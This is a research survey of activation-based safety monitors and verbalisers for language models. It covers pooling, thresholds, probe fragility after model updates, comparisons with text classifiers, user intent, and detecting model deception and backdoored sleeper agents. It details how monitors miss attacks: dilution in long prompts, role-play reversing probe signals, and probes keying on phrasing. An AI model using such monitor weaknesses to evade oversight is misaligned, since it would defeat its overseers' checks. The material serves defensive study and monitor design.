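A user may learn nothing from an accurate description that they could not have learned from the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues examined this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They tested two earlier methods, Patchscopes and LIT, which also use a language model to describe hidden states. In a typical test, they gave the target model a text about a country and asked the verbaliser for the country's currency. With Llama 3, LIT answered 64% of such questions correctly on average and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given only the text, with no hidden states.

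The researchers then reconstructed the text from the hidden states at all positions and gave it to an ordinary copy of Llama 3, which did at least as well as LIT in four of six categories. Success on such tests may therefore mean only that the prompt is recoverable and that the verbaliser can supply the answer itself.

Li and colleagues trained a target model on facts about invented people with invented attributes, to separate its knowledge from the verbaliser's. The target learned the facts, but neither method could extract any of them. In the reverse test, where the verbaliser had learned the facts and the target had not, LIT gave the correct answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing may explain the lowest scores but probably not the highest.

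A natural language autoencoder starts from a copy of its target, which avoids such a mismatch in knowledge but makes it harder to tell whether a fact came from the hidden state or the verbaliser's own weights. A model's advantage in describing its own states also isn't necessarily a sign of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes it to architecture, because a model already works with vectors in its own format, while another model has to learn to translate them.

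Bazzani and Mossing offer some evidence that descriptions of a model's hidden states can give it information that it doesn't get from the text itself. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. They gave it either the text or autoencoder descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states from that text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request. The text must have contained the necessary clues, because the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone. Qwen's hidden states apparently contained these facts in a form that the autoencoder could put into words but Qwen could not use when asked directly.

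Evidence that descriptions reflect the model's processing comes mainly from interventions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into hidden states and added the difference to the model's state. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt gave a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often.

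The researchers take the number experiment as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker interpretation, that the added vector carries the content of the edit and the model may respond to it much as it would to a new instruction. They argue more generally that reconstruction tests only whether a description is enough to identify a state, which it can be without explaining what the state does.

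Users of these tools often want to know why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the descriptions help with this. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. The researchers collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. Claude saw the transcript either alone or with access to one of three tools for reading activations, including a natural language autoencoder.

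None of the tools improved predictions, whether the predictor was Claude, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes conditional usable information as the information a reader can use beyond what another variable already provides. The tools gave these predictors essentially no usable information beyond the transcript. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

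Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. If "information" means mutual information, this cannot be the whole explanation, because anyone with the full hidden matrix and the model can usually recover the prompt, edit it and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues barred the predictors from running the model on edited prompts because doing so would have given them the answer directly.

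## What an activation monitor itself discards

An activation monitor reduces millions of numbers to one yes-or-no verdict, so it has to discard nearly all of its input. For a 1,000-token conversation, the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B produce about 131 million numbers. The table shows how many remain at each step of a simple monitor that reads one layer and only the user's messages, which we assume take up 600 of the tokens.

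| Step | What is left | What the step merges |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a layer | 4,096,000 numbers | Conversations that differ only in other layers |
| Choose positions | 2,457,600 numbers | Conversations that differ only at other positions |
| Project each state onto a direction | 600 scores | States that differ only at right angles to that direction |
| Pool the scores | 1 score | Different sets of scores with, for example, the same average |
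| Apply a threshold | 1 bit | All scores on the same side of the threshold |

Some monitors average the hidden states before projecting them, instead of projecting each state and averaging the scores. The order does not affect the result for a linear probe, because the average of the scores equals the score of the average state, but it usually does for a nonlinear probe.

### Projection onto one direction

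A linear probe's score for a hidden state h is w · h + b, with learned weights w and a constant b. With w = (1, 0, −1), the state (2, 5, 1) scores 2 − 1 + b = 1 + b. The state (7, −3, 6) differs in every entry but has the same score, 7 − 6 + b = 1 + b. In 4,096 dimensions, fixing the score imposes one equation on the entries, so a 4,095-dimensional set of states shares each score.

If w points in the right direction, this is what the monitor should do. Requests to pick a lock and to hot-wire a car produce very different states, but both may deserve a high score. The projection becomes harmful if the model represents the concept along another direction in some conversations. Suppose danger raises the second entry in those conversations. The states (2, 5, 1) and (2, 50, 1) differ greatly in danger, but the probe gives both a score of 1 + b.

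Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a concept can even reverse along a probe's direction. They trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. After a user declared "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data to make the probe more robust. When they replayed a conversation about whether a model is conscious, the new probe still worked on general science questions, but its scores reversed on questions about the model's own consciousness.

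The hidden states still separated the two answers, but the probe's scores had the wrong sign. The researchers suggest that the model was adapting to a role. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Role-play is a common way to get around a model's safeguards, so these shifts may occur in the conversations where monitoring matters most.

A nonlinear probe can combine several directions. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) extended the linear probe to a polynomial. If z is the average of a prompt's hidden states, the score is

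b + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ, with k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64.

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The term for each higher degree k projects z onto 64 more directions, raises each result to the power k and adds them up with learned weights λ. Squaring a projection gives products of entries, such as the product ab that makes XOR readable.

The researchers trained probes to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset that includes many prompts designed to evade safeguards. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, on the test set. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

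| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial gained at most 1.4 points overall, although its accuracy on some categories of harmful prompt was up to 10% higher. The choice of prompts mattered far more. The linear probes scored 10 to 12 points higher on prompts held out from the training set than on the test set, and the polynomials had a similar gap. All these probes also read an averaged state, so even a nonlinear probe could not recover distinctions lost in the averaging.

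### Reading one layer or several

Choosing one layer loses little information in principle, but a simple probe may read some facts more easily from other layers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's monitor for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads the hidden states of all layers, joined into one long vector. The researchers tested a version for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and probes that read fewer layers always did worse.

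Other monitors gain less from extra layers. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), going from one layer to three raised AUROC for harmful responses only from 0.965 to 0.968. For hallucinations, AUROC rose from 0.775 with one layer to 0.796 with three and 0.799 with eight.

*ForeSight* (2026) reports a much larger difference for a monitor that predicts harmful responses early. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best single-layer probe had an F1 of 59.9, while the full method, which combines signals across layers, reached 73.1. But the full method also selects which entries of the hidden states to use. On Mistral-7B, that selection raised F1 from 80.0 with the full states to 86.7, so the extra layers may account for only part of the gain on Llama.

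### Choosing which tokens to read

Reading only the last token takes little compute but often reduces accuracy. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's actions could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice. The probes read layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They were trained on examples written by GPT-4o and tested on six other datasets, most of them written by people. The last-token probe consistently did poorly. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a single state holds earlier context only in "compressed and filtered" form, and pooling over the sequence recovers information that no single position keeps.

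Reading every token can also weaken the signal. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) used some of the same training data with Llama-3.1-8B and found that 53% of the tokens in each example belonged to the chat template, which is the same for high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. If the states at those positions were also the same, averaging over all tokens would shrink the difference between the two classes by more than half. Bajwa and Poesio therefore excluded the template.

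A monitor that reads only the user's prompt can also miss attacks that aren't detectable until the model begins to answer. Cunningham's team found that this was often the case when attackers scattered a harmful question across several functions in a program and asked the model to put it together. The Gemini probes in the study by Kramár and colleagues read only the input.

### Pooling over tokens

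Suppose one token in a 1,000-token text scores 10, the others score −0.1, and the monitor flags anything above 1. The mean is (10 − 99.9)/1,000 ≈ −0.09, almost the same as for a text with no suspicious token, so the monitor doesn't flag the text. The maximum is 10, so a monitor that uses it does. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the hidden states. If each token's weight is proportional to e^score, the suspicious token gets 96% of the weight and the pooled score is 9.6, which is also above the threshold.

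The next table shows what happens if the text gets longer but still has only one suspicious token.

| Length in tokens | Mean | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.09 | 9.60 | 10 |
| 100,000 | −0.10 | 1.88 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 10 |

At a million tokens, attention pooling misses the request too, because the small weights on harmless tokens add up. Taking the maximum score instead makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of a million tokens does so 63% of the time.

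Kramár and colleagues found both problems in probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then hid requests for help with cyberattacks before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, with a linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
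| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum, with the same training as attention | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The researchers selected the design in the last row for further tests. It computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest, so the length of the surrounding text cannot dilute a harmful passage. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, found similar designs based on the maximum. *LongGuard* (2026) found the same dilution in text classifiers, which paid less attention to an unsafe passage as the text around it grew.

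Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's misses from 87.9% to 1.3%. The hidden states therefore already contained the evidence in a form that this type of probe could detect. Slightly too much weight on harmless tokens has little effect in short prompts, so training on short prompts probably does little to reduce it.

The best pooling rule depends on where the evidence appears in the text. For detecting high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues found that attention, softmax pooling (which weights tokens by their scores) and the plain mean worked best. They suggest this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Rules based on the maximum came close only on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may reveal the stakes. A short window can also miss a request that becomes harmful gradually. Google's selected probe, for example, missed 26% of attacks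 that escalated over several turns.

Anthropic's probe has to classify a response while the model is still writing it. Cunningham et al. trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token would not block an answer. In our example, the window around the suspicious token averages (10 − 1.5)/16 ≈ 0.53, which is below the threshold. Sixteen high-scoring tokens in a row would still trigger the probe. The averaging discards isolated spikes by design. It lowered the success rate of attacks, and combining it with a training loss that emphasises the highest-scoring positions lowered the rate further.

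### A good ranking with a poor threshold

The threshold treats a score just above it the same as the highest score the probe can give. AUROC doesn't measure the effect of this loss, because it measures only how well the probe ranks examples. Suppose 60% of harmful prompts score higher than every harmless prompt, and the other 40% score higher than exactly 90% of harmless prompts. The AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches only 60% of harmful ones.

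Real monitors show the same gap. The monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which combined activations with other observable signals, reached an AUROC of 0.957. It caught 64% of positive cases when its threshold was chosen to guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5%, and 74% when the limit was 10%, both short of the paper's 80% target. On a second dataset, a less cautious threshold for the 10% limit caught 81%, but its false-positive rate was 11.4%.

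Most services need far fewer false alarms than that. The best probe in the high-stakes study had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous and a monitor had these error rates, a million prompts would produce 43 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a probe should not be used alone when a false alarm directly affects a user.

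### When the model changes and the monitor does not

Numerical noise barely changed probe scores in Khatri's experiments, but changing the model's weights can change them a lot. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests the model should refuse. Duan then applied the unchanged probes to updated versions of the models, covering 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update in total.

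Quantisation did little damage, lowering AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights, caused a drop of that size in 43% of cases, and QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model in the same way, did so in 54%. Across all updates, probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, and probes for refusals were the least, with large drops in 8%.

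The information usually survived these updates. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and updated models and fits a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, so that the old probe can read them. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered as little as half the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70.

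An update can also ruin a threshold without affecting AUROC. If it adds 2 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but harmless prompts that used to score just below the threshold now trigger an alarm. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in 18 comparisons between publicly released models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. Afterwards, the false-positive rate had at least doubled in ten comparisons and fallen by more than half in one.

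The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when a chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, yet AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Eight of the ten increases came from the half of the study that consisted mostly of base-to-chat changes, which are bigger than most updates. But the most dangerous failure came from an update from one chat version of Mistral to the next, which reduced the probe's detection rate from 74% to 37% while AUROC again barely changed. Duan's AUROC criteria would not have flagged any of the 18 comparisons.

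Mapping the new states back to the old ones did not reliably correct the threshold. In all 27 cases that Shire and Kim tested, the false-positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 with one way of fitting the map. With another, this happened in 13 of the 27. A simpler repair worked better. They scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. This brought the false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons in the first half of the study. To check the detection rate too, a developer needs labelled harmful prompts.

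Describing each example by its angles to other examples can make a monitor less dependent on one model's coordinates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) concatenated the hidden states of all layers and trained probes on each example's angles to a fixed set of 300 or 600 others. If an update rotated all the states together, these angles would not change, but an ordinary probe would be misaligned. After model updates, the angle-based probes kept their performance better than ordinary ones. On the original model, however, their AUROC for detecting unsafe exchanges in one dataset was slightly lower (0.949 versus 0.965).

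### The largest losses and the cost of avoiding them

Pooling long prompts caused the largest loss in these studies, and thresholds caused the second largest, especially after a model update. Extra layers helped by varying amounts, and replacing a linear probe with a nonlinear one helped little. The studies use different measures and tasks, so this order is approximate, but it suggests that developers should fix pooling and thresholds before making the probe more complex.

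Better pooling can be inexpensive to train and run. Google trained its selected probe only on short prompts, and running it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the monitor. Training the attention probe on long prompts solved the same problem but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations did not fit into the processors' memory.

Reading extra layers with a linear probe adds little computation. Cunningham's team estimates that reading all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 entries per state takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. SingProbe's larger reader needs more memory and time for each added layer, so its developers chose to read three. A developer can reduce the polynomial probe's computation by calculating the higher terms only when the lower ones give an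 uncertain answer. This performed about as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe.

The usual remedy for a weak threshold is to send suspicious or uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received about 8% of prompts, produced fewer errors than using either alone. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Anthropic's probe passed on about 5.5%, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used 3.5% as much computation as an earlier one that ran text classifiers on everything.

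The language model in the second stage receives only the prompts that the probe passes on, so it can't catch an attack that the probe misses because of bad pooling. For example, if averaging gives a long prompt with a hidden attack the same low score as harmless code, the probe won't pass that prompt on.

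## Why a prompt does not settle the user's intent

A locksmith and a burglar can both ask "How do I pick a pin-tumbler lock?", and the model then computes the same hidden states for both, apart from numerical noise. A monitor that reads those states can't tell the two users apart, even with better pooling or thresholds. The injectivity theorem doesn't change this, because it shows that different prompts produce different states, and both users sent the same prompt.

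### One prompt from many people

Suppose 10,000 people send exactly this question, and 10 of them are planning a burglary. A monitor that receives only the request, and always gives the same input the same verdict, must flag all 10,000 or none. Flagging them all produces 10 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.1%. Flagging none misses all 10 burglars. Flagging at random doesn't improve precision. A monitor that randomly flagged half the requests would catch five burglars on average, along with 4,995 other people.

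More generally, let p(x) be the probability that someone who sends the text x has a harmful purpose. Flagging x is wrong with probability 1 − p(x), and passing it is wrong with probability p(x). The best a monitor can do on x is the smaller of the two, and its lowest possible error rate is the average of that number over all the texts people send:

minimum error = E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))].

Statisticians call this minimum error rate the Bayes error. More training data or a larger probe can bring a monitor closer to it but never below it. In the lock example, the Bayes error is 0.1%. A monitor that passes everyone reaches that rate, so it is 99.9% accurate even though it detects no misuse.

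Error rates count a missed burglar and a false alarm equally, though the two are rarely equally bad. Let p(x) be the probability that a user who sends prompt x is a burglar. If missing a burglar is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is the better choice when c · p(x) > 1 − p(x). With p(x) = 0.001, c would have to exceed 999. Few people would accept that ratio for lock-picking, but a developer might for a question whose answer could help someone make a biological weapon. The decision then depends on how much harm the answer could do, and reading the prompt more closely won't change it.

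### What activations can add

For fixed weights, the hidden states are a function of the prompt. The prompt here is everything the model receives, including earlier turns and any notes about the user that the service adds. By the data-processing inequality, the hidden states can't contain more information about the user than the prompt does, and if every prompt has its own state, they contain exactly as much. Numerical noise adds no information about the user, because it comes from the hardware and the batch.

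The states computed while the model writes its answer reveal no more about the user than the prompt does. The answer depends only on the prompt and the random draws that pick each token, and those draws are made the same way for every user. But these states can show what the user is about to receive.

Activations can still make the text much easier to interpret. A language model is trained on a great deal of text by people with many different purposes, so it may estimate p(x) far better than a list of suspicious words could. A probe can use that knowledge with very little extra computation. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some safety-critical states can be detected only from activations. In principle, facts about the user cannot be among those states, because anyone with the text and the weights can recompute the activations.

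### Activation monitors against text monitors

If both kinds of monitor work from the same information, neither should always outperform the other, and the results should depend mostly on how each was trained. The published comparisons look consistent with this. *Activation Monitoring*, an early comparison from a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, found simple probes competitive with strong text classifiers. The two made uncorrelated errors, so combining them looked promising.

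The fairest comparison comes from Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and separate text classifiers on the same roughly 70,000 prompts. Half of the prompts were attempts to get information about biological weapons. The text classifiers were smaller models from the same family as the monitored model. The researchers scored each monitor on how many attacks it caught at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

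The two best probes performed better than a classifier that needs about 2% as much computation as the monitored model, but worse than one that needs 9%. One took the highest value of a running average of token scores. The other read the model's state at the end of an added question about whether the prompt was harmful. A probe that simply averaged over the prompt did worse than the smallest classifier. Retraining the model's last layer as a classifier worked about as well as using a separate model that needs 25% as much computation. About 4,000 of the roughly 6,500 attacks in the test were altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions. The rest came from people who had attacked different models without knowing about these monitors. The test therefore doesn't show how well the probes would detect attacks designed to evade them.

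Other comparisons are less even. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared an activation classifier with a commercial-style guardrail model on 105,000 samples, at false-positive rates of 3.7% and 3.0% respectively. The table shows these results alongside those of three studies from earlier sections.

| Study | Measure | Activation monitor | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes cases caught at 1% false positives | 43% | 55% (best language model) |
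| Kramár and colleagues | Weighted error on cyberattack requests | 2.38% (best probe) | 2.04% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Oldfield and colleagues | F1 on harmful prompts | 88.5 (polynomial) | 86.6 (GPT-4o mini) |
| *When Benchmarks Lie* | Harmful requests caught | 65% | 97% |
| *When Benchmarks Lie* | Jailbreaks caught | 60% | 29% |

The guardrail's 97% figure applies to the kind of request it was built to catch. Oldfield's team trained their probes on data from the same collection as the test, but gave GPT-4o mini only a general, unoptimised instruction, so the comparison favours the probes. McKenzie and colleagues tuned their prompts extensively, and their probes overtook the best prompted model on average AUROC only after training on examples from the test collections. They didn't give the fine-tuned text classifiers the same extra examples.

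Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but in their results it has an error of 2.50%, worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). The margins of error are wide, so it is safer to say that the probe performed comparably at a tiny fraction of the cost. The language models were tested with a fixed prompt, but eight alternative prompts did not significantly improve their results.

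*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that asking the model is a reasonable baseline, and that probes can do substantially better with enough training data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the results of direct comparisons so far as mixed. The dependable advantage of activation monitors is that they cost less to run.

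### Probes that learn the wording

A probe can also be much less accurate than the text would allow. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the final hidden state of seven models to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% too, and the probes detected only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar collections.

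The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. When the researchers reworded the harmless prompts, accuracy rose again to 83% to 100%. The probes had learned the phrasing of the harmful prompts in their training data. The error comes from the probes, because the questions about bombs and bread produce different hidden states.

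*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses a harder test, XSTest, in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Probes on four models reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier based on word or character counts. On a second collection, the gap narrowed to 0.67–0.84 compared with 0.64, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. The gap on XSTest doesn't mean that the activations contained something the text lacked, because counting words misses much of a text's meaning.

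The most relevant test for intent uses pairs of requests on the same topic, one asking for help with something harmful and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malicious software after an attack. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) had language models write such pairs and reviewed each by hand. Probes trained on general harmful and harmless prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on similar data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. At their original thresholds, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, so a developer who had checked only XSTest would have expected almost no false alarms.

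Probes trained on the pairs did much better, with an AUROC of 0.98 or more in the three models tested. A classifier trained on word counts from the same pairs reached about 0.95, so the distinction was present in the wording. Schwarz had labelled what each request asked for, not what its sender wanted, so such training could not separate a locksmith from a burglar who sent the same sentence.

### Judging the request instead of the person

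One way around the problem is to apply the label "dangerous" to the request instead of the user's intent. Everyone who sends the same text then has the same correct label, so p(x) is 0 or 1 for every text and the minimum error is zero, although people may disagree about where to draw the line. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues labelled their training data this way, following written rules about which content the model may discuss.

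*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 based on the safety of its answers rather than the user's apparent intent. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, where safety measures how well the answer follows the content policy. For illicit activities, the policy's test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier. An unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is, so the model learns to give general information and leave out the dangerous specifics.

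In a controlled comparison, this approach made answers to dual-use prompts safer than refusal training did, and answers to openly malicious prompts about as safe. But it disadvantages legitimate users, since GPT-5 withheld the technical details in the firework example and a licensed professional who sent that prompt would have to find them elsewhere.

Stated intent still counts under this policy, so a user who announces a plan to blow up a building gets a refusal. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) tested how well models adjust to differences in intent, using benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task. Models often failed to stay safe across all three, and rewording an ambiguous request could change how they handled it. A stated purpose is also easy to fake. If a monitor passes everyone who claims to be a locksmith, burglars will start to claim it too, and p(x) for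 that claim will rise.

### Evidence from outside the prompt

To tell users apart, a monitor needs information that differs between them, and the rest of the conversation is the easiest to get. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of the attacks that escalated over several turns, about half as many as the selected probe. But it also flagged 20% of similar conversations that stayed harmless, compared with 11% for the probe.

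An account's history can help even when each conversation looks innocent. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question about locks, and 10 of them are burglars. Five of the burglars have also asked how to tell whether a house is empty, and so have about 10 (0.1%) of the other people. Flagging everyone who asked about locks gives a precision of 0.1%. Flagging only the accounts that asked both questions raises precision to about 33%, but misses five burglars. A probe that reads only the lock question can't make this improvement, because the other question is not in the prompt.

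Patterns across accounts can provide further evidence of intent. One person could spread the steps of a plan over 20 accounts, none of which looks unusual, and a provider might connect them through payment details or near-identical wording. Kramár and colleagues describe their monitor as a possible supplement to such user-level strategies, but do not study those strategies. Schwarz suggests that services use verified evidence of a user's role and authorisation, together with rate limits and human review, but does not test any of these. For example, a locksmith could verify their licence once and avoid further false alarms, and a burglar would find a licence harder to fake than a claim in a prompt.

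Comparing an account's questions over time raises a privacy objection, because the provider has to keep records about people who are nearly all innocent. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes for sensitive attributes, such as a user's vulnerabilities, could make manipulation or surveillance easier. Keeping activations instead of text would not protect users' privacy, since SipIt can recover the prompt from them.

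Instead of keeping conversations, a provider could store one flag for each, delete the flags after a few months, and let staff read the text only when an account collects several. This is less intrusive, but a record of repeated flags is itself sensitive, and the provider would have to decide in advance which questions to flag. If it hadn't flagged questions about empty houses, it would have deleted the evidence that separated the five burglars from almost everyone else.

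## Detecting deception from the model's activations

Activations can reveal information about a model's deception that the transcript doesn't contain. They can't do this for a user's intent, because that intent is outside the model. Suppose a user asks which country Timbuktu is in, and two models both answer "Niger" instead of Mali. One model learned the wrong country during training. The other learned the right one, but its training also taught it to get geography questions wrong. The two conversations match word for word, so a monitor that reads only the text must give them the same score. But hidden states depend on the weights as well as the text, and the two models have different weights, so their hidden states can differ.

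This advantage shrinks when the lie comes from the prompt. If a system prompt tells the model to give wrong answers, a text monitor with access to that prompt can read the instruction too. Activation monitors could help most with lies that come from training, but existing probes are worst at detecting those.

### Three kinds of false answer

A model might answer "Niger" for any of three reasons.

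| Case | Country the model represents | What a probe could find |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the answer and says something else | Mali | A conflict between what it represents and what it says |
| It never works out the answer | None in particular | At most, signs of uncertainty |
| It represents the falsehood as true | Niger | Nothing that marks the answer as false |

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false, so only the first case counts as lying.

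If the model represents "Mali" while saying "Niger", a probe can look for the conflict at the end of the question, just before the model picks its answer, or in the answer itself. Later positions are harder to interpret because once "Niger" is part of the text, a probe might detect only that the sentence is false, not that the model knew this when it wrote it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a possible feature that responds to false statements regardless of who wrote them, which they think would still be useful to a lie detector. A developer can also ask the model afterwards whether it lied and read the hidden state at its reply.

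When the model never works out the answer, there is no hidden truth for a probe to find. But if the model is guessing, it may spread its probability over several countries, and a probe can detect that. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' real accuracy. In other domains, they tracked only how concentrated each model's answers were. A model that answers "Niger" every time would therefore look reliable, even if it had learned to say "Niger" as a reflex and never computed the right country.

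If the model represents a falsehood as true, its state may look just like the state that produces a correct answer. The injectivity theorem doesn't help, because the states for questions about Timbuktu and Bamako can differ in ways unrelated to which answer is right. Someone has to check the answer against an outside source.

A conflict between a truth probe and the model's answer doesn't prove that the model is lying, because the probe may be wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a study of such conflicts, found them spread fairly symmetrically, with no notable cluster of examples in which the model seemed to intend to deceive. Combining the probe's prediction with the model's gave better results than using either alone, which suggests that they are imperfect ways of predicting the answer, with different errors.

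### Probes trained on prompted lies

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect "sleeper agents", models in which researchers had planted a backdoor. Researchers can tell from the backdoor's trigger when such a model is misbehaving, but not whether it is deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may be carrying out a conditioned reflex, in which case a probe that detects it may not detect a model that plans its deception.

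Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes specifically to detect strategic deception, and several later studies use their method as a baseline under the name "Apollo probe". The training data pair factual statements with system prompts that call for either honesty or deception. In their rebuilt version, Cooney and colleagues cut the last five words from each statement and trained the probe on the hidden states of the last five remaining tokens, at one layer. In use, the probe averages its score over the tokens of the model's answer. Its threshold is meant to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset.

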